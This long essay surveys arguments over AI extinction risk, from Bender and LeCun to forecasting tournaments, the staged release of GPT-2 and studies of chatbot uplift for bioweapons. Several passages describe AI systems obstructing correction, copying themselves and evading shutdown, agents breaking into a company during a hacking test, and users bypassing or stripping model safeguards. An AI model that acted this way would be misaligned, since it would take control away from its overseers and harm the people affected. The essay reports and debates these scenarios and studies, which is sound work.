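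Jacobs found a tension in Andreessen's essay. Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate". A few pages later, he says that AI is only code and that it is silly to attribute motives to it. He could fairly answer that the tutor would act patiently without feeling anything. But someone who calls an AI patient because of how it acts has no good reason to object when others say, on the same grounds, that it is pursuing a goal.

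### Form without meaning

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, also denies that language models have minds, but draws nearly the opposite political conclusion. She wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) with Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The paper describes a language model as stitching together sequences of words according to how they combined in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by probability. A parrot can say "good morning" without greeting anyone. On this account, a chatbot's reply is similar, and the reader supplies the meaning out of a habit of assuming that fluent language has a speaker behind it.

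Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller had illustrated the idea in 2020 with an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns, and eventually cuts the line and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks one of the islanders, who asks for help making a weapon from sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, and can't give useful advice.

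Bender thinks that models do not understand what they produce, and that this is a reason to distrust the companies that sell them. The 2021 paper warned of the energy that large models use, of training data too vast for anyone to inspect, of the prejudices in that data, and of fluent text that people would believe. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is largely a marketing term and that boosters and doomers both exaggerate what the technology can do. They want rules on transparency, personal data and accountability. Bender and Andreessen agree that the machine has no mind, which reassures him but alarms her when a hospital or welfare office uses one. Most of their disagreement over regulation comes from whether they trust the people who deploy it.

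The chess program plays superbly without understanding what a queen or a war is, so a system can pursue a goal successfully without understanding it in Bender's sense. But Bender's argument, unlike Andreessen's, also includes a claim about ability. If a model can only recombine text, it should fail as the octopus does whenever a plan depends on how the world works, and a system that fails like that will not outmanoeuvre anyone.

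That argument was a more persuasive reason for calm in 2021 than it is now. Developers have since trained models by rewarding them for correct answers and for code that runs, which ties their output to something other than patterns in text. Mythos Preview can break into a computer, which requires working out how a particular program will respond to particular inputs. Philosophers still dispute whether this involves understanding, but the answer makes little difference to someone whose computer is broken into.

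### A technology like print or markets

The most developed alternative comes from four scholars in different fields. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that a large model, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, is a way for people to use what other people know. A market price summarizes what many buyers and sellers know and want, but loses most of the detail. A language model summarizes an enormous body of text in a similar way. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors to Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit, and argue that we mistake chatbots for characters because we have always learned from stories about characters.

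Farrell and colleagues concede much more than Andreessen does. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not perceive a changing world, build new models of it and form new goals, since human brains do. They claim only that today's large models are a different kind of system, and that making them bigger will not turn them into agents.

Two of the four, Farrell and Shalizi, developed the argument the following year. *AI as Social Technology* (2026) calls it "a category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. Farrell and Shalizi use Andreessen's phrase but are not his allies. They quote his description of AI as "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone" as an example of the mythology they want to get rid of.

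Farrell and colleagues also differ from him on policy. They point out that societies built institutions to limit the damage from earlier technologies of this kind. These included editors, peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance and securities regulators for markets. They worked unevenly, needed constant revision, and came about only because people campaigned for them. Someone who takes this history seriously will expect AI to need new institutions, and worry about who owns the models and who loses income to them.

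Farrell and Shalizi also have the best answer to the chess program example. They say a language model is not an optimiser. An optimiser adjusts the model's parameters during training, but the finished model produces likely text and does not search for the best way to reach a goal. They cite research by Hägele and colleagues which found that models tend to become "hot messes" as they reason for longer. If this is right, a large model's failures should be scattered and inconsistent. Such failures could still cause serious accidents, but a system that cannot stick to a plan is unlikely to take over the world.

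This objection runs into difficulty because developers now also sell agents built on models. An agent receives the result of each step and can try again, so it can keep working towards an outcome even if the model inside it only predicts text, just as a chess program can play to win using simple arithmetic. The comparison with a library catalogue, which Farrell and colleagues also make, does not fit agents, because a catalogue does not run commands on a computer. Researchers can measure how long an agent stays on course, and the results may change from one generation of models to the next. Since Farrell and colleagues accept that artificial agents are possible, they would have to change their minds if the measurements contradicted their view.

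### Harm without malice

If Andreessen is right that no machine will ever want anything, an AI will not hate people, resent working for them or rebel for the sake of freedom. Anyone who feared AI because they assumed that clever things naturally seek power should be less afraid. Whatever a system pursues must then have come from its training, its instructions or its surroundings, which is reassuring because people can try to change all of those.

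A badly specified task is dangerous even when the machine doing it has no wants. OpenAI's boat-racing program had none, and it still never finished the race. Farrell and Shalizi give more examples, although they use them to make a different argument. One, borrowed from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, is about Netflix researchers trying to train systems to produce "good art" by maximising the hours that people spend watching. A far worse example involves a bureaucracy, which also has no desires of its own but can do appalling harm by working toward the wrong number. In China under Mao, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

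A defender of Andreessen could answer that people caused the famine and could have stopped it. That is true, so examples like these do not establish the whole runaway-capability position, which also requires that people fail to correct the mistake. But people can fail to correct a mistake even when no machine resists. In China, officials' careers depended on the false figures. A company whose revenue depends on an AI system may be slow to notice its faults or reluctant to switch it off. Russell's robot adds the possibility that the system itself would obstruct the correction.

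The no-wants argument rules out malice, but it does not refute most of the extinction argument. None of the conditions that the extinction argument needs, from planning to a failure of correction, requires the machine to want anything. To defeat it, Andreessen would have to show that a machine without wants cannot plan persistently towards a result, and he does not try to.

### Whose expertise counts

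The view reached new readers in September 2026, when the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a young Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, caused renewed alarm. The science writer Philip Ball argued in Prospect that the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" and has little to do with numbers or probabilities. He thinks the AI industry has been allowed to set the terms of debate, helped by a long tradition of stories about artificial beings that turn on their makers, from *Frankenstein* to *The Terminator*. He still lists disinformation, job losses and the power of the companies as present dangers, and accepts that people with bad intentions could use AI to disrupt the internet or even, though with difficulty, to help make biological weapons.

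Much of Ball's essay is about whether machines resemble people. He notes that very few cognitive scientists share Geoffrey Hinton's suspicion that today's AI is conscious, and he quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks we are quicker to see consciousness in systems that use language. Ball recalls that people would have ridiculed the idea that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was conscious. They would have been right, but Deep Blue didn't need to be conscious to win. Ball makes a good case against treating chatbots as persons, but a machine that is not a person may still be able to beat people at something more important than chess.

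Ball also reports that Bender objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She says journalists treat people inside the industry as authorities, whether they are enthusiastic or terrified, and confine the critics to a "sceptics box". The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* replied "Wow. Oh my god." when Hinton said that a chance of extinction above 10% was "not unreasonable".

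Bender is right that building a language model does not make someone an authority on meaning, consciousness or how societies absorb new technology. Linguists, historians and social scientists know more about these subjects than most engineers do, and a presenter with some of that knowledge could have asked Hinton what his estimate was based on. By the same standard, expertise in linguistics does not qualify anyone to judge whether an agent will keep to its assigned task, or whether its operators will notice if it doesn't. The people best placed to find out are those who test such systems, and many of them work for the companies that Bender distrusts.

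## 2023 to 2024: the case that the alarm is premature

Someone can think the warnings of 2023 came far too early without accepting Andreessen's claim that machines cannot have goals. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told reporters in Paris that June that there was "no question" machines would eventually outsmart people, but he called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He thought such machines were many years away and that experts could be trusted to keep them safe. He and other sceptics also made four other arguments, some of which have held up much better than others. They argued that current systems lack dangerous abilities, that nobody can design safety for a machine that doesn't exist yet, that people will have chances to intervene, and that talk of extinction distracts from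 present harms.

### What the machines could not do

LeCun was calm mainly because he thought language models could not do what taking control would require. In October 2023 he told the Financial Times that they could not plan or reason and did not understand how the world works (remarks repeated in CoinGeek's *Fear of AI becoming threat to humanity is preposterous*). He said that no car could teach itself to drive in about 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can.

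He also argued mathematically that a language model could never carry out a long plan. A model writes one token, or fragment of text, at a time, and he assumed that each token has a probability e of sending the answer permanently off course. The probability that an answer of n tokens is right is then (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts.

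The formula's weak point is the word "permanently", which assumes that a model cannot detect and correct its mistakes. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It did better on hard mathematics when it had longer to work, the opposite of what the formula predicts. Another of LeCun's predictions was more plainly wrong. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by the following year.

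Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. He argued that networks recognise patterns well but are unreliable when a case differs from their training data, and that developers would need to combine them with explicit rules like those in algebra or ordinary software. GPT-4, released a year later, was plainly better than its predecessors, so deep learning had not hit a wall in 2022. His complaint about reliability has held up better, since models still produce false statements that sound confident. In 2025 he argued that recent gains came partly from letting models write and run code, much as he had recommended. He may deserve credit for that, but a system that can carry out an attack is equally dangerous whether its ability comes from the network or from the code it runs.

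Marcus is sceptical about superintelligence but alarmed about the AI that companies already sell, and he has never treated its unreliability as a reason to relax. He signed the pause letter, and in May 2023 he told a US Senate committee that AI needed its own regulator.

Melanie Mitchell doubts that success on a test shows what people think it shows. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she described several fallacies that have misled AI researchers since the 1950s, including the belief that doing well at a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence. In 2023 she and her colleagues gave people and GPT-4 simple puzzles that required working out a rule from a few coloured grids. People solved 91% of them and GPT-4 solved 33%.

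By 2025 the best models matched human accuracy on these puzzles when they received the grids as text. Mitchell's group then asked the models to state the rules they had used, and found that they often relied on superficial features instead of the intended idea. Such shortcuts can fail when conditions change, but this finding is much less reassuring than the original gap in accuracy. A newer test, ARC-AGI-3, puts the solver into unfamiliar games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score below 1% in March 2026. In September it reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using the set-up it treats as comparable between models.

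LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs. He still holds the same conclusion, which Forlini (2026) reported in October 2026 in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. But he now describes the technology differently. In 2023 he said that models could not really reason. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that AI merely reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to Park (2026), in the Korean report *Yann LeCun: AI ruling humanity is science fiction*. That exception is significant because writing software is a large part of the work an AI would have to do to speed up AI research.

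LeCun still maintains that AI is not clever enough to control humanity, that progress will be gradual, and that a machine needs a grasp of the physical world that current models lack. His company, AMI Labs, is trying to build machines that have this grasp, and if it succeeds, one of his reasons for not being alarmed will no longer hold.

That November, El Louadi (2025) made the broader claim in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had observed any of the conditions for an AI catastrophe. He found no case of sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since Good described it. He also argued that progress was getting more expensive. Annual research spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

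The exam scores are poor evidence because the leading models were already close to 90%, so their gains would have shrunk however fast their abilities were improving. The lack of any observed self-improvement is a fair reason to ask people who predict an intelligence explosion for more evidence. But if an explosion can begin only once AI does most AI research, nobody should expect signs of it in the decades before that.

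### The jet engine that nobody had built

LeCun's best-known comparison is between AI and the turbojet. In Paris he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. The comparison doesn't depend on what current models can do. He still uses it, and in Seoul he said that with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

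He is right that nobody can work out the detailed safety of an unknown design. But the British engineer Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, and anyone who saw his drawings could have begun to worry about fire and broken turbine blades. Many AI safety researchers would say they are in a similar position. They do not know what a superintelligent system would look like, but they have already seen trained systems exploit the gap between what developers reward and what they intend.

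When LeCun compared AI to aviation in TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, the magazine added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error that made flying safe. Two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in 1954. Investigators put the fuselage of another in a tank of water, pressurised it repeatedly, and found that the metal cracked. Later airliners were safer as a result. This worked because a crash killed only the people on board, so others survived to investigate it.

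LeCun told TIME that no sensible engineer would put a thousand passengers on an untested jet, and that the same goes for AI. The comparison supports him if AI fails the way airliners did, in accidents that people survive and learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that tests on a weaker system cannot establish how a much stronger one will behave, and the comparison with jets cannot settle whether they are right.

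LeCun proposes building fixed objectives into a system so that it could not produce an action that violated them. He told TIME that choosing those objectives would be hard, but no harder than what people have managed before, since it resembles writing laws. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that people often break laws. LeCun could answer that his machine would be unable to violate its objectives. The harder problem is that a machine that followed its objectives perfectly would also follow the mistakes in them, whereas courts interpret laws that turn out to be badly worded.

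Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, thinks this difficulty is exaggerated. In 2015 he compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In late 2023 he tried to get GPT-4 to kill everyone. He gave it a pretend function that would start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that people cause most of them. GPT-4 chose milder options, such as a publicity campaign about climate change, however he worded the request. This is decent evidence against the crude version of the Midas story, in which a machine follows its instructions with no idea what people meant, but weaker evidence about systems that can tell when someone is testing them.

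### Chances to stop

Several sceptics argue that people would have to make a series of bad decisions before a machine could threaten them. Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent and tamper-proof computer was "don't build one", and LeCun said much the same in Paris, adding that any AI would run in a data centre with an off switch. Blake Richards and three other AI researchers made the fullest version of this argument in the magazine Noema in July 2023. They wrote that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and make its chips, so it would have reason to keep people alive until machines ran the whole economy. They argued that this was a long way off and that people could change course at many points before then.

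Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention argument, and they think the later checkpoints are close to worthless. A machine far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking could earn money on financial markets, copy itself to other computers, and make itself so useful to power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage. They see more promise in the earlier decision about whether to build such a machine at all. But people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, which is difficult because new abilities often surprise developers. Rival companies would then have to agree to stop. They note that no leading laboratory joined the pause in 2023, when much less money was at stake than there might be later.

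Their reply to the later checkpoints partly follows from how they define superintelligence. If a machine is better than people at nearly everything, it is also better at preventing people from switching it off. This doesn't answer someone who expects years of weaker machines that people could switch off and learn from. The failure of the pause letter shows that a warning from experts was not enough by itself, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because in 2023 nobody could point to a disaster, and companies might behave differently after one.

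Swoboda and colleagues use the name "Argument from Human Frailty" for the view that AI becomes dangerous when people design it carelessly, trust it too much or misuse it. On this view, there are already good reasons to guard against all of these failings, so governments can reduce the risk of catastrophe without studying machine takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues agree with much of this but reject the conclusion, because someone has to study how a catastrophe might happen to know which human failings matter most. The premise that every catastrophe needs a human failing could also become empty, since almost any accident can be blamed on one afterward. Some failings may also be impossible to correct.

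Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, made a similar argument in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he blames the break-in on OpenAI's recklessness, which he compares to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway. He thinks superintelligence is many inventions away, if it is possible at all, and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

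Newport may be right about the cause, but his explanation undermines another sceptical argument. LeCun assumes that competent engineers will test AI carefully and refuse to build what is unsafe. If the leading companies are as reckless as Newport believes, they can't be relied on to do either. Newport accepts this and calls for outside intervention.

### Does talk of extinction distract?

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Its editors thought the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged investment, weakened the case for regulation, and let a small group of technologists dominate the debate. Timnit Gebru called the warnings a diversion by people who were themselves investing in AI. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the technology's social effects, called much of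 the talk "more rhetoric than grounded analysis" (*Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence*, AI Now Institute, 2023). Mitchell also said in 2024 that the focus on extinction takes attention away from what matters now.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for these critics' claim that alarm about AI drives investment and distracts from present harms. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. Politicians also continued to address present harms. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The Biden administration's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction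 is possible, for instance if safety researchers see no point in removing prejudice from training data. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, and this is a reason to check their examples carefully.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives make the public less concerned about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would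 differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI was capable of, how likely various outcomes were, and how much those outcomes would matter.

The headlines about extinction led readers to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently, and in the first experiment these readers rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms too. Only one result fits the critics' claim. In May, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

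This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary readers forget about bias and job losses. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, and it does not cover the people Gebru and the Nature editors were mainly worried about. A reader can rate two dangers highly on separate scales, but a legislative committee with time for one bill has to choose between them, as does a foundation with a fixed budget. Finding out whether talk of extinction changes those choices would require studying hearings and grants.

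Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy groups, doubt the value of extinction warnings for a different reason. They argue that the warnings have failed to mobilise the public, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, the warnings may neither win the public support Yudkowsky wants nor distract people from present harms, as Gebru fears.

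In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the *Nature* editors misunderstood how to manage risk. The worse a possible disaster would be, he says, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and he suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that could end the species. Anyone who dismisses the danger must therefore be extremely confident, and he doubts the editors had the expertise to be that confident.

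One objection is that this rule would let anyone stop anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but his reply is only as reliable as their estimates. His principle is also a reason to investigate a danger, not to ban the technology.

### Who expects what

Survey results on human extinction vary widely with who is asked and how the question is worded. Taylor reported that at a Yale event in June 2023, 42% of 119 chief executives said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years, and the other 58% said it never could. "Could" may mean anything from a bare possibility to a real prospect, so the poll is better evidence of the mood that summer than of how likely anyone thought extinction was.

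In autumn 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in California, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The median estimate that advances in AI would cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, was 5%. When the question specified that people's inability to control AI would be the cause, the median rose to 10%. These medians are inconsistent, because a catastrophe with one particular cause can't be more likely than a catastrophe with any cause. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but most of them evidently had no settled number in mind. Still, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the risk at 10% or more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a fringe is worried.

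The Forecasting Research Institute, founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, compared experts with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, with 169 participants. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

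| Study | Group | Estimate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Concerned participants | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 25%, then 20% |
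| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Sceptics | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.1%, then 0.12% |

The superforecasters have a better record than most experts, but they earned it on questions that resolve within a year or two, and they were badly wrong about AI. On average, they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute later found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and how worried they were about extinction, so that accuracy is apparently little help in judging who is right about 2100.

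### Why so few people change their minds

At the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, 67% of the audience agreed beforehand that AI research and development poses an existential threat. After hearing Bengio and Tegmark argue for the motion and LeCun and Mitchell argue against it, 64% agreed. The side that gains votes wins, so LeCun and Mitchell won, but most of the audience still disagreed with them. The shift was small, and it came from a self-selected audience after one evening.

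Participants in the persuasion tournament had months to persuade each other, and they barely converged either. So in 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They spent about two months reading, arguing and questioning each other. In the results, published in March 2024, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, which left the concerned group's estimate more than 150 times as high.

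Misunderstanding did not fully explain the participants' disagreement. They differed surprisingly little about the next few years, and not very much about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of some extremely bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The sceptics' confidence was therefore mostly about this century. They expected AI to develop slowly and people to adapt, and thought that anyone predicting something as unusual as extinction needed very strong evidence. The concerned group thought that building something cleverer than people was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise.

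*Why They Disagree* reached a similar result without bringing anyone together. Three business-school researchers used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. They paired each optimistic conclusion about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, and judged that 82% of the 9,182 pairs were contradictory. They then looked for the disagreements that led to the others. About 40% of these concerned cause and effect, such as whether many well-behaved AIs could contain a bad one, while 26% concerned forecasts, 19% present facts, and 11% values.

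The main example is LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. Both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree over whether more capable systems will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. Human reviewers accepted 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, so the extraction seems sound. Still, the guests on one technology podcast may have more values in common than the public does, and a linguist like Bender would probably find the debate too narrow.

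Field's survey of AI experts suggests that some disagreement comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, on which much of the case for alarm depends, and the least worried respondents knew the least about such ideas. But the causation could run the other way, since people who already fear AI are more likely to read about the reasons to fear it. Most respondents (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

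If the dispute is mainly about forecasts and causes, events should eventually narrow it. The participants in the adversarial collaboration looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds. The best question they found was whether independent testers would report that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Both groups said such a report would make them more worried. They estimated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between them.

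## 2019 to 2024: the case for restricting access to dangerous capabilities

People can support keeping dangerous capabilities away from the wrong users without settling any of these forecasts about 2100. The first well-known attempt to restrict access came in 2019, four years before the open letters of 2023, and concerned a model that could do little more than write plausible paragraphs.

### GPT-2

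OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training data and training code, because it feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. It released only a version with 124 million parameters. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of the announcement's authors.

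OpenAI released the rest in stages: a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, says the gaps between releases gave the company time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, working with OpenAI, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. When OpenAI released the full model, nine months after announcing it, the company said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

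By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. That same month, two recent Brown University graduates published their own full-sized copy, which cost about $50,000 in computing to train. OpenAI's caution therefore delayed public access to a model of that size by about six months.

Many language researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 from the start. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported two common complaints: that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to get attention. The EFF, a digital rights group, thought it was risky to hint at dangers without giving evidence for them. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that someone had to create them if none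 existed.

Critics of access restrictions still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. Anyone has been able to download it since 2019 and no disaster has followed, which is good evidence that this model was not very dangerous. Supporters see the delayed release as useful practice that did little harm, and several other laboratories held back their own largest text generators. They can also argue that a precaution may be reasonable even when the danger turns out to be small. But practice with a fairly harmless model is weak evidence of whether a delay would help with a dangerous one, and the copy from Brown suggests that it might not help for long.

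### An argument about users

The access-control position starts from the fact that most users of a powerful tool mean no harm, but a few may be able to do a great deal of it. Suppose that 100 million people use a model and that one in ten million, or ten people in total, would use it to attempt mass murder. If the developer admits only 10,000 researchers, and they are no more trustworthy than anyone else, the chance that the group includes even one such person is about one in a thousand. Limiting the number of users therefore provides most of the protection, even before anyone checks their backgrounds.

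Restricting access to a capability reduces its benefits as well as its harms. Restriction makes the most sense when a few people can deliver most of the benefit, as vaccine researchers can, and when a single malicious user could do enormous damage. It makes much less sense for a chatbot that helps children with their homework, or for dangers such as spam, where one more abuser adds only a little harm.

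Supporters often want vetted users to get a capability before others do. A software company that gets early access to a tool for finding flaws can repair its products before criminals have the same tool. A head start is less useful in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than repairing a program. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, a later plan, includes "trusted access" for qualified defenders.

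Vetting can miss dangerous people. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who would have passed almost any check. A developer that chooses which users to approve might also favour people who will not embarrass it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral "staged release board" could choose who gets early access.

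A developer that offers a model only through its own service can record requests, refuse some of them, close accounts or withdraw the model. OpenAI released GPT-3 this way in 2020, partly for commercial reasons and partly because it could cut off people who misused it. Once a developer publishes the weights, it permanently loses these powers, and users can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*.

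Giving model weights only to approved people has not worked well. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week the weights were circulating on file-sharing networks. Stability AI planned to let people try its image generator Stable Diffusion online before publishing the weights, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days. Vetting is therefore much more useful when approved users get access to a service and the developer keeps the weights.

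Offering a model as a service does not guarantee safety. Users find ways around its safeguards, and a company often cannot tell whether someone looking for flaws in a program wants to fix or exploit them. Open weights also have advantages. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and researchers can examine a model that its developer might otherwise change or retire. Supporters of open models further object that access control gives a few companies too much power.

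### The biological evidence

Biological weapons became the main example of a danger that might justify restrictions, although the most quoted early result, the repurposed drug-design system, was about chemistry. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug-discovery company reported it in 2022. Swoboda and colleagues note that some of the chemicals it designed were potentially deadlier than known weapons, but Urbina's team made none of the chemicals, so their toxicity was only predicted. The software was a specialised design program, so restrictions on chatbots would not have affected it.

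Amodei made the case about chatbots to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find in textbooks or through a search engine. He said AI could already supply some of this knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably, and warned that it might supply all of it within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. His evidence was a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity specialists, but Anthropic kept the details private, so other researchers could not check it. According to *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, he asked for government-funded testing of the most powerful systems.

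Neither Urbina's result nor Amodei's testimony showed how much a chatbot added to what a person could already find online. Two studies published in January 2024 tried to measure this uplift by comparing people who had only the internet with people who also had a language model. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) did one of them, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, for RAND, a research institute that advises the US government. They asked teams to play attackers and write a plan. The other, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), reports a trial in which individuals answered research questions.

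| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 teams of three | 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students |
| Time allowed | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | One session of up to five hours |
| Models | Two unnamed models from summer 2023 | GPT-4, without web browsing or other tools |
| Measure | Viability of a written plan, from 1 to 9 | Accuracy of answers, from 1 to 10 |
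| Average change with a model | 0.22 points lower | 0.88 higher for biologists, 0.25 higher for students |
| Statistically significant? | No | No |

The expert judges in the RAND study thought no team's plan was good enough to carry out. Three additional teams had access to a model. Two of them knew little about biology or AI, and their plans came last and third from last among the fifteen. The other team, skilled at bypassing safeguards, had the highest score, but its members had learned the biology from published papers. A team's score seemed to depend more on its members than on whether it had a chatbot.

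Twelve teams are too few to rule out a modest effect. The published figures imply a 95% range from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. OpenAI acknowledged that its own trial could detect only very large effects. Participants did slightly better with GPT-4, and OpenAI concluded that access to the model may help experts find information. In both cases, "not significant" means only that the researchers could not distinguish the effect from chance.

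The studies also differed in how readily their models answered questions, which matters for open weights. One of the models in the RAND study refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. OpenAI gave its biologists a research version of GPT-4 that answered such questions directly. The RAND result therefore partly reflects how well the safeguards worked, and it is less reassuring about models with public weights, because users can remove their safeguards.

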